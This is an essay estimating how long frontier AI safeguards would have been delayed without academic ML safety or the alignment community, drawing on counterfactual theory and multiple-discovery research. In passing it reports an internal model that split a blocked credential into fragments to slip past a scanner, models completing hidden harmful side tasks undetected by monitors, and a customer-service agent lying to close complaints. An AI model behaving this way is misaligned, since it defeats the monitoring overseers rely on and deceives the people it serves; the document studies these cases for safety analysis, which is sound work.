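# Estimating which research community's absence would have most delayed today's AI safeguards

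## The safeguards, the communities and why the question is asked

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, add safeguards before releasing them. They filter inputs and outputs, monitor the models in use, test them for dangerous abilities, restrict the riskiest configurations to vetted customers, and train the models to refuse some requests. The ideas behind these safeguards came from several research communities and from a good deal of ordinary engineering. We can only estimate how much any one community mattered, because we cannot observe how the safeguards would have developed without it.

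One concrete version of the question is which protections in a 2026 frontier model would be missing, and which would have arrived later, if nobody had worked on academic ML safety from 2016 onwards. Academic ML safety is university-centred research on how machine-learning systems fail when their inputs are hostile, strange or different from the training data. The delays probably matter more than the absences. A company that sells a chatbot to the public has its own reasons to filter out requests for malware, so it is hard to believe that a 2026 model would have no filter at all. More plausibly, the filter would have arrived two years later and missed more of those requests.

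### What protects a 2026 model

A safeguard here means a technique or practice in use at AI companies that makes a model less likely to cause harm. The best lists of safeguards are in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and protections.

The innermost safeguard is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare model outputs, a reward model learns their preferences, and the developer trains the main model to score well on the reward model. With AI feedback, another model compares the outputs, usually against written principles. Developers still use both human preferences and written principles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training towards the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution, and also hiring crowd workers for "preference selection".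 Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. Developers also train specifically against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

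Training leaves gaps, so developers add classifiers, which are separate models that score a user's request or the main model's reply and block it if the score is too high. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has classifiers that block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research tasks. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Some classifiers score the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, rather than the text. OpenAI added such classifiers with GPT-5.6.

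Monitoring does a similar job for models that act. A 2026 model can run for hours on its own, writing code and operating software. Before each step, it usually writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought). OpenAI runs classifiers over both the reasoning and the actions, and the system halts a task when they flag something unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company applies this monitoring to every external use of Astra that involves tools, and that doing so takes significant computing power.

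Anthropic (2026) gave models a harmful side task to complete without an automated monitor noticing, and the results show how much readable reasoning helps the monitor. The small model Claude Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, it succeeded 6% of the time on one test, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. This safeguard may not last, because OpenAI found that Astra controls what appears in its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. If a safeguard works for only a few years, a two-year delay in its arrival takes away much of its useful life.

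Dangerous-capability tests act as safeguards only through rules that tie their results to consequences. OpenAI's rules place a model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working exploits without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached this level, which required stronger protections during development as well as at release. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be above CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2.

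One safeguard is to restrict who can use a model. Anthropic offers the same model under two names, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme. OpenAI likewise opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

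These layers overlap, which makes it harder to estimate what any one of them is worth. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version with its system-level classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. The versions with full production safeguards refused all of them, so a user would not have noticed that one layer had all but failed. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. A world without one safeguard could therefore still have the protection, as long as the others held.

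### Two communities

Academic ML safety is the easier of the two communities to recognise, because its members share topics and places of publication. Some study robustness, which is whether a model still behaves correctly after someone has altered its input, by accident or on purpose. Others work on anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. Distribution shift is the slower version of that problem, in which conditions gradually change after the model goes into use and the training data no longer reflects them. These researchers publish mostly at machine-learning conferences.

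The problems studied in robustness research clearly resemble those that present safeguards face. A jailbreak is an input that an adversary has altered to produce a bad output, and a misuse classifier has to handle requests that its developers never saw. But this resemblance is weak evidence that the safeguards grew out of that research, because a security engineer who had never read a robustness paper would also think of testing a filter with hostile inputs.

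The alignment community consists of researchers in nonprofits, companies and universities who are motivated by the risk that advanced AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend. Some of its organisations now appear in the system cards. Anthropic cites outside testing by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, and by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

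The two communities can overlap, because one is defined by subject and venue and the other by motive. A doctoral student who works on adversarial inputs because she fears misaligned AI belongs to both. Neither community matches the categories used in counts of papers. In *The state of global AI safety research*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-data project, counted about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or about 2% of AI research. The prominent clusters in that count include data poisoning and out-of-distribution detection, which are clearly academic ML safety, but also algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which mostly are not. A count of articles also misses alignment work that appeared only in a blog post or stayed inside a company.

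### Everyone else who builds safeguards

An estimate that covers only these two communities will overstate their contribution, because other people would have built some of the safeguards anyway.

General research on reinforcement learning and language came earliest. Preference training needs an algorithm that adjusts a model towards higher reward, and a language model good enough to be worth adjusting. Researchers with no special interest in safety supplied much of both. The same language models now make good classifiers, since a model that can follow a conversation can also judge whether it is about nerve agents.

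Company product teams build safeguards in response to their own incidents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that ran for long periods and kept looking for ways around its restrictions. When a scanner blocked an access credential, the model split the credential into two fragments and reassembled them at run time to avoid detection. Each step could pass inspection by itself, so after pausing access and writing new tests from the incidents, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. The incidents explain why OpenAI built the monitor when it did, but not how it knew what to build. People there already had the habit of reading a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent, and that habit may owe something to alignment research, so the company may not deserve sole credit for the safeguard.

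Computer security contributed practical methods more than theories, such as sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running untrusted code), hired attackers, identity checks and investigations of suspicious accounts. OpenAI uses similar methods against distillation, the training of a rival model on the outputs of OpenAI's own. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a defence that combines adversarial testing, model training, classifiers, restrictions on the programming interface and investigations of coordinated extraction. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones.

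Content moderation is the source people most easily forget. Online platforms had to detect images of child sexual abuse whether or not anyone was doing research on AI safety. They match uploads against databases of known images and use classifiers to find new ones. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) complain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of these classifiers, all of them opaque. So misuse classifiers already existed as products, though not very accountable ones, in an industry with its own laws, charities and suppliers. When OpenAI released its own classifier in November 2026, it had help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of such images. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*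 that, by OpenAI's early internal figures, reviewers would have 48% fewer images to look at and would find about as many abusive ones as with the company's existing system. This history is evidence against any claim that misuse classifiers would not exist without academic ML safety, but it is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that classifiers which hold up against determined attackers would have come later.

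### Counterfactuals and but-for effects

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. A contributor's but-for effect is the outcome with that contributor minus the outcome without it, assuming everyone else is free to react.

Suppose that a skip catches fire in a busy shopping street. A woman phones the fire brigade at 14:00 and the engine arrives at 14:10. She made the call, and the brigade's log has her name in it. But twenty other people were standing there with phones, and if she had stayed at home one of them would have noticed within a minute or so that nobody was calling. The engine would have arrived at 14:11. Her but-for effect on the arrival is one minute. Now put the same woman on an empty country road beside a burning barn, where the next car comes forty minutes later. She does exactly the same thing, and the log entry looks the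 same, but her but-for effect is now forty minutes and perhaps the barn. (The times are invented.)

The clause that leaves everyone else free to react matters most here. If the other twenty people couldn't move, the woman in the shopping street would look as important as the one on the country road. The same mistake with safeguards is to remove a community's papers from history and assume that no other laboratory would have noticed the problem.

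For a safeguard, the outcome of interest is often its arrival date. The counterfactual delay is then the date the safeguard would have arrived without the community, minus the date it did arrive. A delay of zero means that the community did not affect the timing, though it might still have affected the safeguard's quality.

### Who wants to know, and why lists of inventors do not tell them

Funders have the most direct interest in this question. A foundation that paid for robustness research in 2018 would like to know whether it bought protections the world would otherwise lack, or the same protections a few months sooner. Researchers face the question when they choose a field, and companies face it when they move staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is transferring more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to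 alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Somebody had to judge what those people would add, given who was already working on the same problems. Historians want the answer for its own sake, because explaining how AI safeguards came about partly means explaining what caused them.

All of these people could look up who invented each safeguard, but that would help them less than they might expect, because it wouldn't tell them how long the safeguard would have taken to appear otherwise. Frontier safety policies, the company documents that tie capability thresholds to required protections, have a clear origin. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first such policy followed in September of that year. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to write one, and by December 2025 twelve had published theirs, nine of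 them with capability thresholds. Still, a company or a regulator might have arrived at thresholds by 2024 anyway, since matching precautions to the size of a hazard is a familiar idea. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now call for something similar. Both came after the first company policies, and their drafters may well have borrowed from them, so anyone who cites them as evidence that lawmakers would have developed the idea on their own has to show that the drafters worked independently.

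Citation counts have the same defect. ETO found that the average AI safety article had 33 citations, against 16 for the average article across AI, which is decent evidence that other researchers used or at least noticed the work. But a paper published three weeks before an equivalent one can collect most of the citations for both, and a result that nobody else was close to finding can go almost uncited if companies adopt it without writing papers. Google leads ETO's ranking of organisations by highly cited safety articles, followed by Stanford and MIT, but the ranking doesn't show whether Stanford would have published Google's results a year later.

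## Stating exactly what is removed and what is measured

If Google had not done its safety research, the delay before Stanford published the same results would depend partly on what happened to Google's researchers. If they had never existed, Stanford might well have published a year later than Google did. If Google had only closed its safety team just before the work began, some of the team might have moved to Stanford and published the results there a few months late.

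Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, illustrates the same problem with a breakfast of oatmeal. What Virmajoki would have eaten without the oatmeal seems to depend on why there was none. If nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. If the children had eaten all the oatmeal, there would have been bread, and Virmajoki would have eaten that. Virmajoki does not find this difficulty serious, because we can suppose the oatmeal gone and leave the rest of the kitchen unchanged. On this view, the puzzle arises because people treat "had there been no oatmeal" as if it meant "in the likeliest circumstances in which there is no oatmeal".

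This is good advice for a historian who wants to know what difference the oatmeal made, but it suits a funder less well. When a foundation withdraws its grants, the researchers still exist and can apply elsewhere, so an estimate meant for that foundation should remove only the grants.

### What to take away

For academic ML safety, the most drastic option is to remove the people. This also removes everything else that several hundred able researchers would have done, so the estimate mixes the value of their subject with the value of their talent. Removing only the funding should cause a shorter delay, because some researchers would continue with other grants and some would move into neighbouring topics. If we remove only institutions, such as workshops and doctoral programmes, the people and the money remain, but researchers would take longer to find funding.

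Removing an idea rarely works. If we suppose that nobody thinks of testing a filter with hostile inputs, we have to say for how long, which is what we wanted to estimate. We can sensibly suppose that certain people did not have the idea, but that amounts to removing those people from the topic.

The starting date also matters. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railroads. In a passage quoted on the wiki nLab, the philosopher Weinryb objects that Fogel looked at 1890 without asking how the country could have reached that year with no railroads. Weinryb argues that Fogel should have started around 1830, when railroads arrived, and worked forward. He takes the point from Jon Elster, who in 1978 told historians to look for a branching point, a moment from which events could have led to the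 situation they want to imagine.

If we remove academic ML safety in 2022, its earlier papers remain available and its graduates already work at the companies, so we measure only the last few years of its influence. If we remove it in 2016, six more years of papers and training disappear, but everyone else also has six more years to fill the gap. An earlier date removes a larger contribution but may not cause a longer delay.

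We also have to specify what the removed researchers would have done instead. Most would probably have done other machine-learning research, some of which would have made models more capable. A few might have joined company product teams and built filters there, in which case a safeguard could have arrived earlier. To learn what the subject contributed, it is best to assume that they did whatever their nearest colleagues were doing. If we assumed that they vanished, we would be measuring what those people would have contributed in any occupation.

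Some researchers belong to both communities, and how we classify them can reverse the ranking. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Where people in both communities count | Delay without academic ML safety | Delay without the alignment community |
|---|---|---|
| As academic ML safety | 24 months | 12 months |
| As alignment | 6 months | 36 months |

Academic ML safety looks twice as important in the top row, and the alignment community looks six times as important in the bottom one. The rows differ only in which community the people in the overlap are assigned to. Anyone comparing the two communities should therefore compute the answer under both assignments. If the same community comes out ahead each time, the dispute about membership doesn't affect the ranking. If the order flips, as it does here, the ranking mostly reflects how somebody sorted the people in the overlap.

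### What to measure

We also need to define the outcome exactly. We could ask when the same technique would have arrived, or when anything that does the same job would have. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) asks researchers to specify whether they expect a change in the past to produce one specific world, a set of worlds with certain features, or any world other than the real one. The choice matters because specific outcomes are improbable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safeguard embodies five design choices, and that another group would have made each of them the same way with a probability of one half, independently of the rest. The chance that the group would have built exactly the same thing is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A researcher who counts only the same technique will nearly always conclude that it would not have arrived, even if six other techniques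 would have protected people equally well.

For most purposes, the outcome to measure is the arrival of any safeguard that does the same job. A substitute should count only if it stops about as much of the harm without blocking many more innocent requests. For example, a list of forbidden words and a trained classifier both block harmful requests, but the list misses harmful requests that avoid those words.

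The estimated delay also depends on whether the milestone is first publication, first deployment or general adoption. Without METR, the concept of a frontier safety policy might have appeared two years late while general adoption slipped by only six months, because the pressure on companies to adopt something came from elsewhere. Or the late start might have delayed adoption at every company by the full two years. First publication mostly matters for the history of ideas. First deployment and general adoption are better milestones for protection, and they can give different answers when one careful company adopts a practice long before its competitors.

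The last choice is how to measure time. Calendar delay is simple, but a safeguard is useful only once there is something to guard against. Let S be the date when a safeguard comes into use and C the date when models reach the ability that makes it necessary. The period of exposure is S − C, which is negative if the safeguard comes first. Write S′ and C′ for the same dates in the counterfactual world. Then:

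- calendar delay = S′ − S
- delay relative to capability = (S′ − C′) − (S − C) = (S′ − S) − (C′ − C)

The delay relative to capability is the delay of the safeguard minus the delay of the dangerous capability. If the safeguard comes four years late and the capability three years late, the world is exposed for one extra year. If the safeguard comes two years late and the capability three, exposure is a year shorter than it really was, even though the safeguard is late by the calendar. The two measures should nearly agree for academic ML safety, since its absence would probably not have changed C by much, but they can differ a lot for the alignment community.

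### Tests from philosophy and history

The usual philosophical account of counterfactuals comes from David Lewis. On his view, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the possible worlds that contain A and otherwise differ least from ours. He allowed a small miracle just before A, after which the ordinary laws hold again. Here, that means history matches ours until the start of 2016, when university departments fail to take up the subject, and everyone acts on their usual motives from then on. Earlier history doesn't have to change to make the departments' lack of interest seem natural.

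Lewis also developed an account of causation based on counterfactuals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a broken window. Suzy's throwing a rock was a cause because the window would not have shattered otherwise, whereas Billy's tying his shoes was not, because it would have shattered anyway. Philosophers now generally agree that this simple version fails, largely because of backups. If Billy stands ready with a rock of his own, Suzy still breaks the window, even though it would have broken without her. The same is true of the woman who phoned the fire brigade from the crowded street. A community can therefore have a counterfactual delay of zero and still have caused a safeguard in the everyday sense.

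For deciding whether a particular historical counterfactual is any good, Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria:

- **Clarity.** Specify the supposed change and the outcome, and vary one cause at a time.
- **Cotenability.** The principles that link the change to the outcome must be consistent with each other and with the change.
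- **Minimal rewriting.** Alter as few well-established historical facts as possible.
- **Theoretical consistency.** The linking principles should agree with well-established theory.
- **Statistical consistency.** They should also agree with well-established statistical generalisations.
- **Projectability.** The principles should have testable implications that hold up against further observations.

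Estimates about safeguards most easily go wrong on cotenability, which requires a counterfactual's assumptions to be compatible with one another. Fogel supported his claim about railroads by supposing that, without them, Americans would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. Elster objected that a society able to produce cars that early would almost certainly have built railroads too. The same problem arises with the claim that without academic ML safety, companies would soon have done the same research because the problems were obvious and the tools were available. Anyone who claims this has to suppose something that kept universities from taking up such obvious problems but did not stop companies. A refusal by public funders to pay for the research would meet that condition, but a general belief that neural networks never fail on strange inputs would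 not, because company engineers would have shared it.

Virmajoki thinks this criterion demands too much. We can ask what would have followed if a bacterial culture had contained 8,000 cells instead of 4,000, even though its growth rate makes 8,000 impossible at that hour, and the answer is clearly 16,000 an hour later. That seems right where a law fixes the next step. But no such law fixes who takes up a research topic, and the reason one group stayed away is often our best evidence about whether another would have stepped in.

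Lebow argues that in a minimal rewriting of history, the nature of the changes matters more than their number. For example, some historians have claimed that timely public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death. This seemingly modest change would have required the authorities first to believe that people could affect the spread of disease, and then to impose severe limits on trade against the merchants' wishes. Several small, realistic changes may be more plausible than one change with hidden requirements like these.

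The criteria about theory and statistics are harder to meet. Lebow says that the social sciences have few if any generally accepted theories, and nobody has a well-established theory of when companies invent safeguards. The projectability criterion is more useful. If someone argues that companies build safeguards once incidents start to cost them money, we can check whether companies did so in other areas, such as content moderation.

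Lebow also warns about long chains of events. In his deliberately extravagant example, Mozart lives to 65 and founds a new style that holds romanticism in check, which restrains nationalism and prevents both world wars. Even if each of five steps has a probability of 50%, the whole chain has a probability of only 3%. Lebow also asks what might bring history back to its old course. Had the Spanish Armada landed an army in 1588, Spain would almost certainly have conquered England, but some historians believe that the English would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon under Philip II's less capable successor. Similarly, the absence of a research community may have a large effect in 2019 that has mostly faded by 2026.

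### A world without the alignment community

People in the alignment community have debated a much bigger removal. In a scenario one of them published online, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, never talks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom or to Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who in reality later helped found DeepMind and OpenAI. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never start to worry about those dangers. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist, and Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the AI work.

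Large language models still arrive in this world, but quietly, as a cloud service for businesses. Vendors see no reason to pay for human preference data, since it is expensive and they expect a compliance department can add a blocklist later. Models trained with as much computing power as GPT-3.5 appear in 2025 and models the size of GPT-4 in 2026, each about three years after the real ones. A telecom company's automated agent learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already called, and the industry responds by adding dashboards. By 2026 academics have found that preference training reduces customer complaints and makes operators complacent, and vendors sell it as a way to reduce variance. Cheap hardware and new money then set off a rush to build far larger models in 2027, which companies immediately use internally. Safety begins to look urgent only in 2028.

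The dates let us calculate the delay relative to capability. The first frontier safety policy actually appeared in 2023, the same year as GPT-4. In the scenario there is still no such policy in 2028, a calendar delay of at least five years. A model of GPT-4's size is delayed by about three years, which leaves at least two extra years of exposure. The author says the story is not evidence, so this only illustrates the calculation. It also shows how a later start can be worse, because the safeguards are delayed more than the models, and the final stage of development goes faster because chips have kept improving.

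One critic replied that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much more like ours, perhaps six months to a year behind in AI progress. Philosophy classes already covered thinking machines, films showed robot takeovers, everyone knew about Deep Blue's chess victory, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were already predicting when computers would overtake people. The critic acknowledged that Yudkowsky introduced founders to funders, but argued that many people were looking for such opportunities and other founders and funders would have met. The author answered that this treats technology as predetermined, and questioned whether Microsoft and Facebook, given their incentives, would have bet on language models. The author added that solar power was just as possible in the 1980s but languished for a couple of decades.

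I think most readers would agree that the critic has the better case on when capable models would have arrived, since so many people wanted them. But alignment also gets less attention in the critic's scenario, and on that issue the author's point about founders is persuasive.

The length of the capability delay can determine whether removing the alignment community increases or reduces the world's exposure. Suppose that without this community a safeguard comes two years late. If capable models come six to twelve months late, as the critic believes, the world is exposed for 12 to 18 months longer. If they come three years late, as in the scenario, it is exposed for a year less.

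Another reader objected that the story might need more than one point of divergence, and the reply was that any counterfactual involves many assumptions. That is true, but some of the assumptions here have little to do with the alignment community. In the scenario, for example, pressure from European antitrust regulators helps push ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing advanced chips, into licensing its technology to several other firms. This makes chips easier to produce and speeds up the dangerous final years. Under the standard of minimal rewriting, this change should not be part of the scenario.

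The same reader later suggested that events could have returned to our own course if chatbot companions had harmed some of their users and the public had demanded that companies instil human values in the models. In answer to the wider criticism, the author argued that engineers would have used step-by-step reasoning as a handy trick and patched the model's mistakes one at a time, without ever thinking of the model as something with goals. This distinction is useful for safeguards because a company can track errors very well and still not look for signs of bad intent in a model's reasoning.

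In a separate discussion, one participant estimated that the community sped up AI by around five years in expectation, and another gave only about a 3% chance that the speedup exceeded a decade. A third argued that even a ten-year head start would eventually shrink to less than four years, because video games would have kept funding better chips and latecomers would have moved quickly through the easy steps. These are guesses by people close to the events, and their spread is a reason to use a wide range for C′.

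Removing a community that also helped found AI companies changes the danger from AI as well as the safeguards against it. One way to handle this is to make two estimates. Virmajoki points out that a cause can affect an outcome both directly and through an intermediate factor, here the companies, and that we may hold that factor fixed as long as we say so. The first estimate keeps DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in place and measures what alignment research did for safeguards. The second allows the companies to disappear and measures the whole community's effect, including any acceleration of AI development. The first is easier to make but less plausible as history, because someone else would have to found those companies for other reasons.

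### One question, filled in

Even the wording of a precise question can affect the answer. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when some peaceful outcome to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent outcomes became impossible. Logically the answers should match, but the experts thought it substantially more possible that events could have gone differently when they considered the violent outcomes. It is therefore worth asking both by what date a safeguard would surely have arrived and until what date it might still have been missing.

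Here is a completed specification for academic ML safety. The settings are illustrative, and a different user could reasonably change them.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| What to remove | University research on robustness, anomaly detection and distribution shift |
| How it disappears | Public and private funders decline to pay for it at universities |
| Starting date | 1 January 2016; earlier papers remain available |
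| What the researchers do instead | Other machine-learning research, in the same proportions as their colleagues |
| People in both communities | Compute once with them removed and once with them kept |
| Everyone else | Free to react, including companies and the alignment community |
| Outcome | Any defence that stops at least as many disguised misuse requests as the first strong misuse classifier, with no more false alarms |
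| Milestone | First use in a frontier model open to the public |
| Units | Months by the calendar, and months relative to the date when models could meaningfully help with the misuse |
| Form of the answer | A median and an 80% range for each unit |

In the counterfactual, funders stop paying for university research on robustness, anomaly detection and distribution shift at the start of 2016. The researchers do other machine-learning work instead, and everyone else is free to react. The question is how many months later a public frontier model would first have had an equally effective defence against disguised misuse requests. This delay is measured both by the calendar and relative to the models' ability to help with that misuse.

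## Estimating when someone else would have invented it

Once we have specified the counterfactual, the length of the delay depends on how soon someone else would have produced a comparable defence. We can't observe this directly, but a century of research on how often people make the same discovery independently gives a rough idea of which estimates are plausible.

### How often people invent the same thing

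*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. According to *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010), the two sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

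The sociologist Robert Merton called these repeated discoveries multiples, and discoveries that happened only once singletons. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples. On this view, other researchers were also on their way to each singleton, but stopped when they read the published paper. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton's evidence included scientists' concern for priority, which makes most sense if they believe that rivals are close behind. That seems reasonable, but the hypothesis is hard to refute because its defenders can explain away any singleton by saying that its publication stopped others from making the same discovery.

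Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, was more careful about inevitability. He pointed out that we know which scientists made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. We therefore don't know how many researchers it takes, or how good they have to be, to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders pay for only one group to avoid wasteful duplication, the discovery may no longer be inevitable, at least for a while. Merton also thought that one scientific genius makes discoveries that a considerable number of other scientists would eventually have made between them.

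*The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011), a patent law paper, argues that two or more teams, working separately, invented almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. The paper's explanations for this pattern are more useful here than its claim about how common it is. Many inventors respond at once when customers start to want something new or when a component suddenly becomes cheap. Most inventions are also small steps from existing ones, so people who know the existing ones are likely to try the same next step. Misuse classifiers were a small step of this kind once good language models existed.

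Critics reply that lists of multiples count loosely similar inventions as the same one. *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (Howells and Katznelson, IPWatchdog, 2011) gives the light bulb as an example. Lemley credits it to Sawyer and Man, but their lamps lasted only a few hours. Edison's lasted about a hundred times longer and made electric lighting economically viable. The blog post *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) argues more generally that Lemley assumes simultaneous inventions are interchangeable. I think the critics are right, which is why I count a substitute safeguard only if it stops about as much harm as the original.

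Seeing something is also different from following it up. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, recounts that several people came across X-rays before Wilhelm Röntgen did. Two men in Pennsylvania made similar pictures six years earlier and filed them away. William Crookes, who invented the type of tube Röntgen used, noticed that photographic plates fogged near it, but he blamed faulty equipment. We can't infer from these earlier sightings how long it would have taken someone else to investigate, even though X-rays could be called a multiple discovery because of them.

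### From lists to rates

A list of multiples shows that different people can independently make the same discovery, but not how often they do. Measuring how often requires a count of all discoveries, including those that nobody repeated. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews several attempts to measure this.

| Setting | What counted as a repeat | Share repeated |
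|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1966 | Another researcher got to the respondent's current project first | about 2.5% |
| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Two teams worked independently on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduced the same lasting technical term in the same year | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patents, applications from about 1996 to 2012 | The patent office had to rule on which applicant invented first | about 0.02% |

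Only 1.2% of the scientists said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, and Clancy doubles this to get the survey figure, assuming the average project was half finished. The biology figure is firmer because structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, usually in confidence, so the database records both teams even if one publishes first.

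The management researcher Michaël Bikard developed an algorithm to find what he calls idea twins. It looks for pairs of scientific papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets, which suggests that they see the two papers as reporting the same finding. It found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. Dividing one number by the other wouldn't give the rate of idea twins, as Clancy explains, because the algorithm can only detect pairs in which both papers have enough citations. Bikard mainly wants the pairs to help show how the place where an idea appears affects what becomes of it, just as studies of human twins help to separate genes from environment.

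Clancy also estimates how long an idea would take to appear if its first discoverer dropped it. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54–67%. This suggests much less redundancy than Merton and Lemley had in mind. But important problems attract more researchers. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the annual chance is 10%, the chance that nobody has published the idea after 20 years falls to 12%.

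The ideas most at risk of delay are those whose importance nobody sees until later. Clancy gives an example from mathematics during the Cold War, when American and Soviet researchers had little contact. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. Safeguards also differ in how early people see their importance. By 2023 it was obvious that chatbots needed some way to refuse requests for malware, but in 2016 far fewer people saw a reason to study how to monitor a machine's reasoning.

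These rates are too low to apply directly to safeguards, because they mostly measure how often others reach the same result and leave out different results that would do the same job.

### Sparse autoencoders, a double invention

Researchers discovered sparse autoencoders for language models twice in the autumn of 2023. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for studying what happens inside a model, so it affects users less directly than a filter or a monitor does, but its history is short and unusually easy to date.

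The tool addresses a common difficulty in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Many of the neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activations, and the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that converts the activations x into a much longer list of features f, and then reconstructs the activations from those features:

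- f = ReLU(Wx + b)
- x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fⱼ|

The squared term penalises bad reconstructions. The sum penalises the network for using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. If training succeeds, only a few features are active for any given word, and a person can often tell what each one represents.

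In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which used small open models from the Pythia family. To measure how understandable a feature was, they had another language model describe it and then predict, from the description alone, where it would be active. Their features scored better than individual neurons and directions from standard statistical methods. About three weeks later, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its researchers extracted more than 4,000 features from a 512-neuron layer of a tiny language model, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The two groups applied the method to different parts of their models and set up the matrix D differently, but for almost any practical purpose they had the same invention.

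Removing only Cunningham's group delays the method's first publication by three weeks, and removing only Anthropic's doesn't delay it, so each group on its own looks almost dispensable.

But both groups belonged to the alignment community and read the same work. In 2022, Anthropic researchers published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which showed how overlapping directions could arise in small networks and suggested sparse methods for separating them. At the end of that year, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge released early results with sparse autoencoders on artificial data, and Sharkey later co-wrote the September paper. If the alignment community had been absent, both groups would have been absent too, along with the papers that prompted their work.

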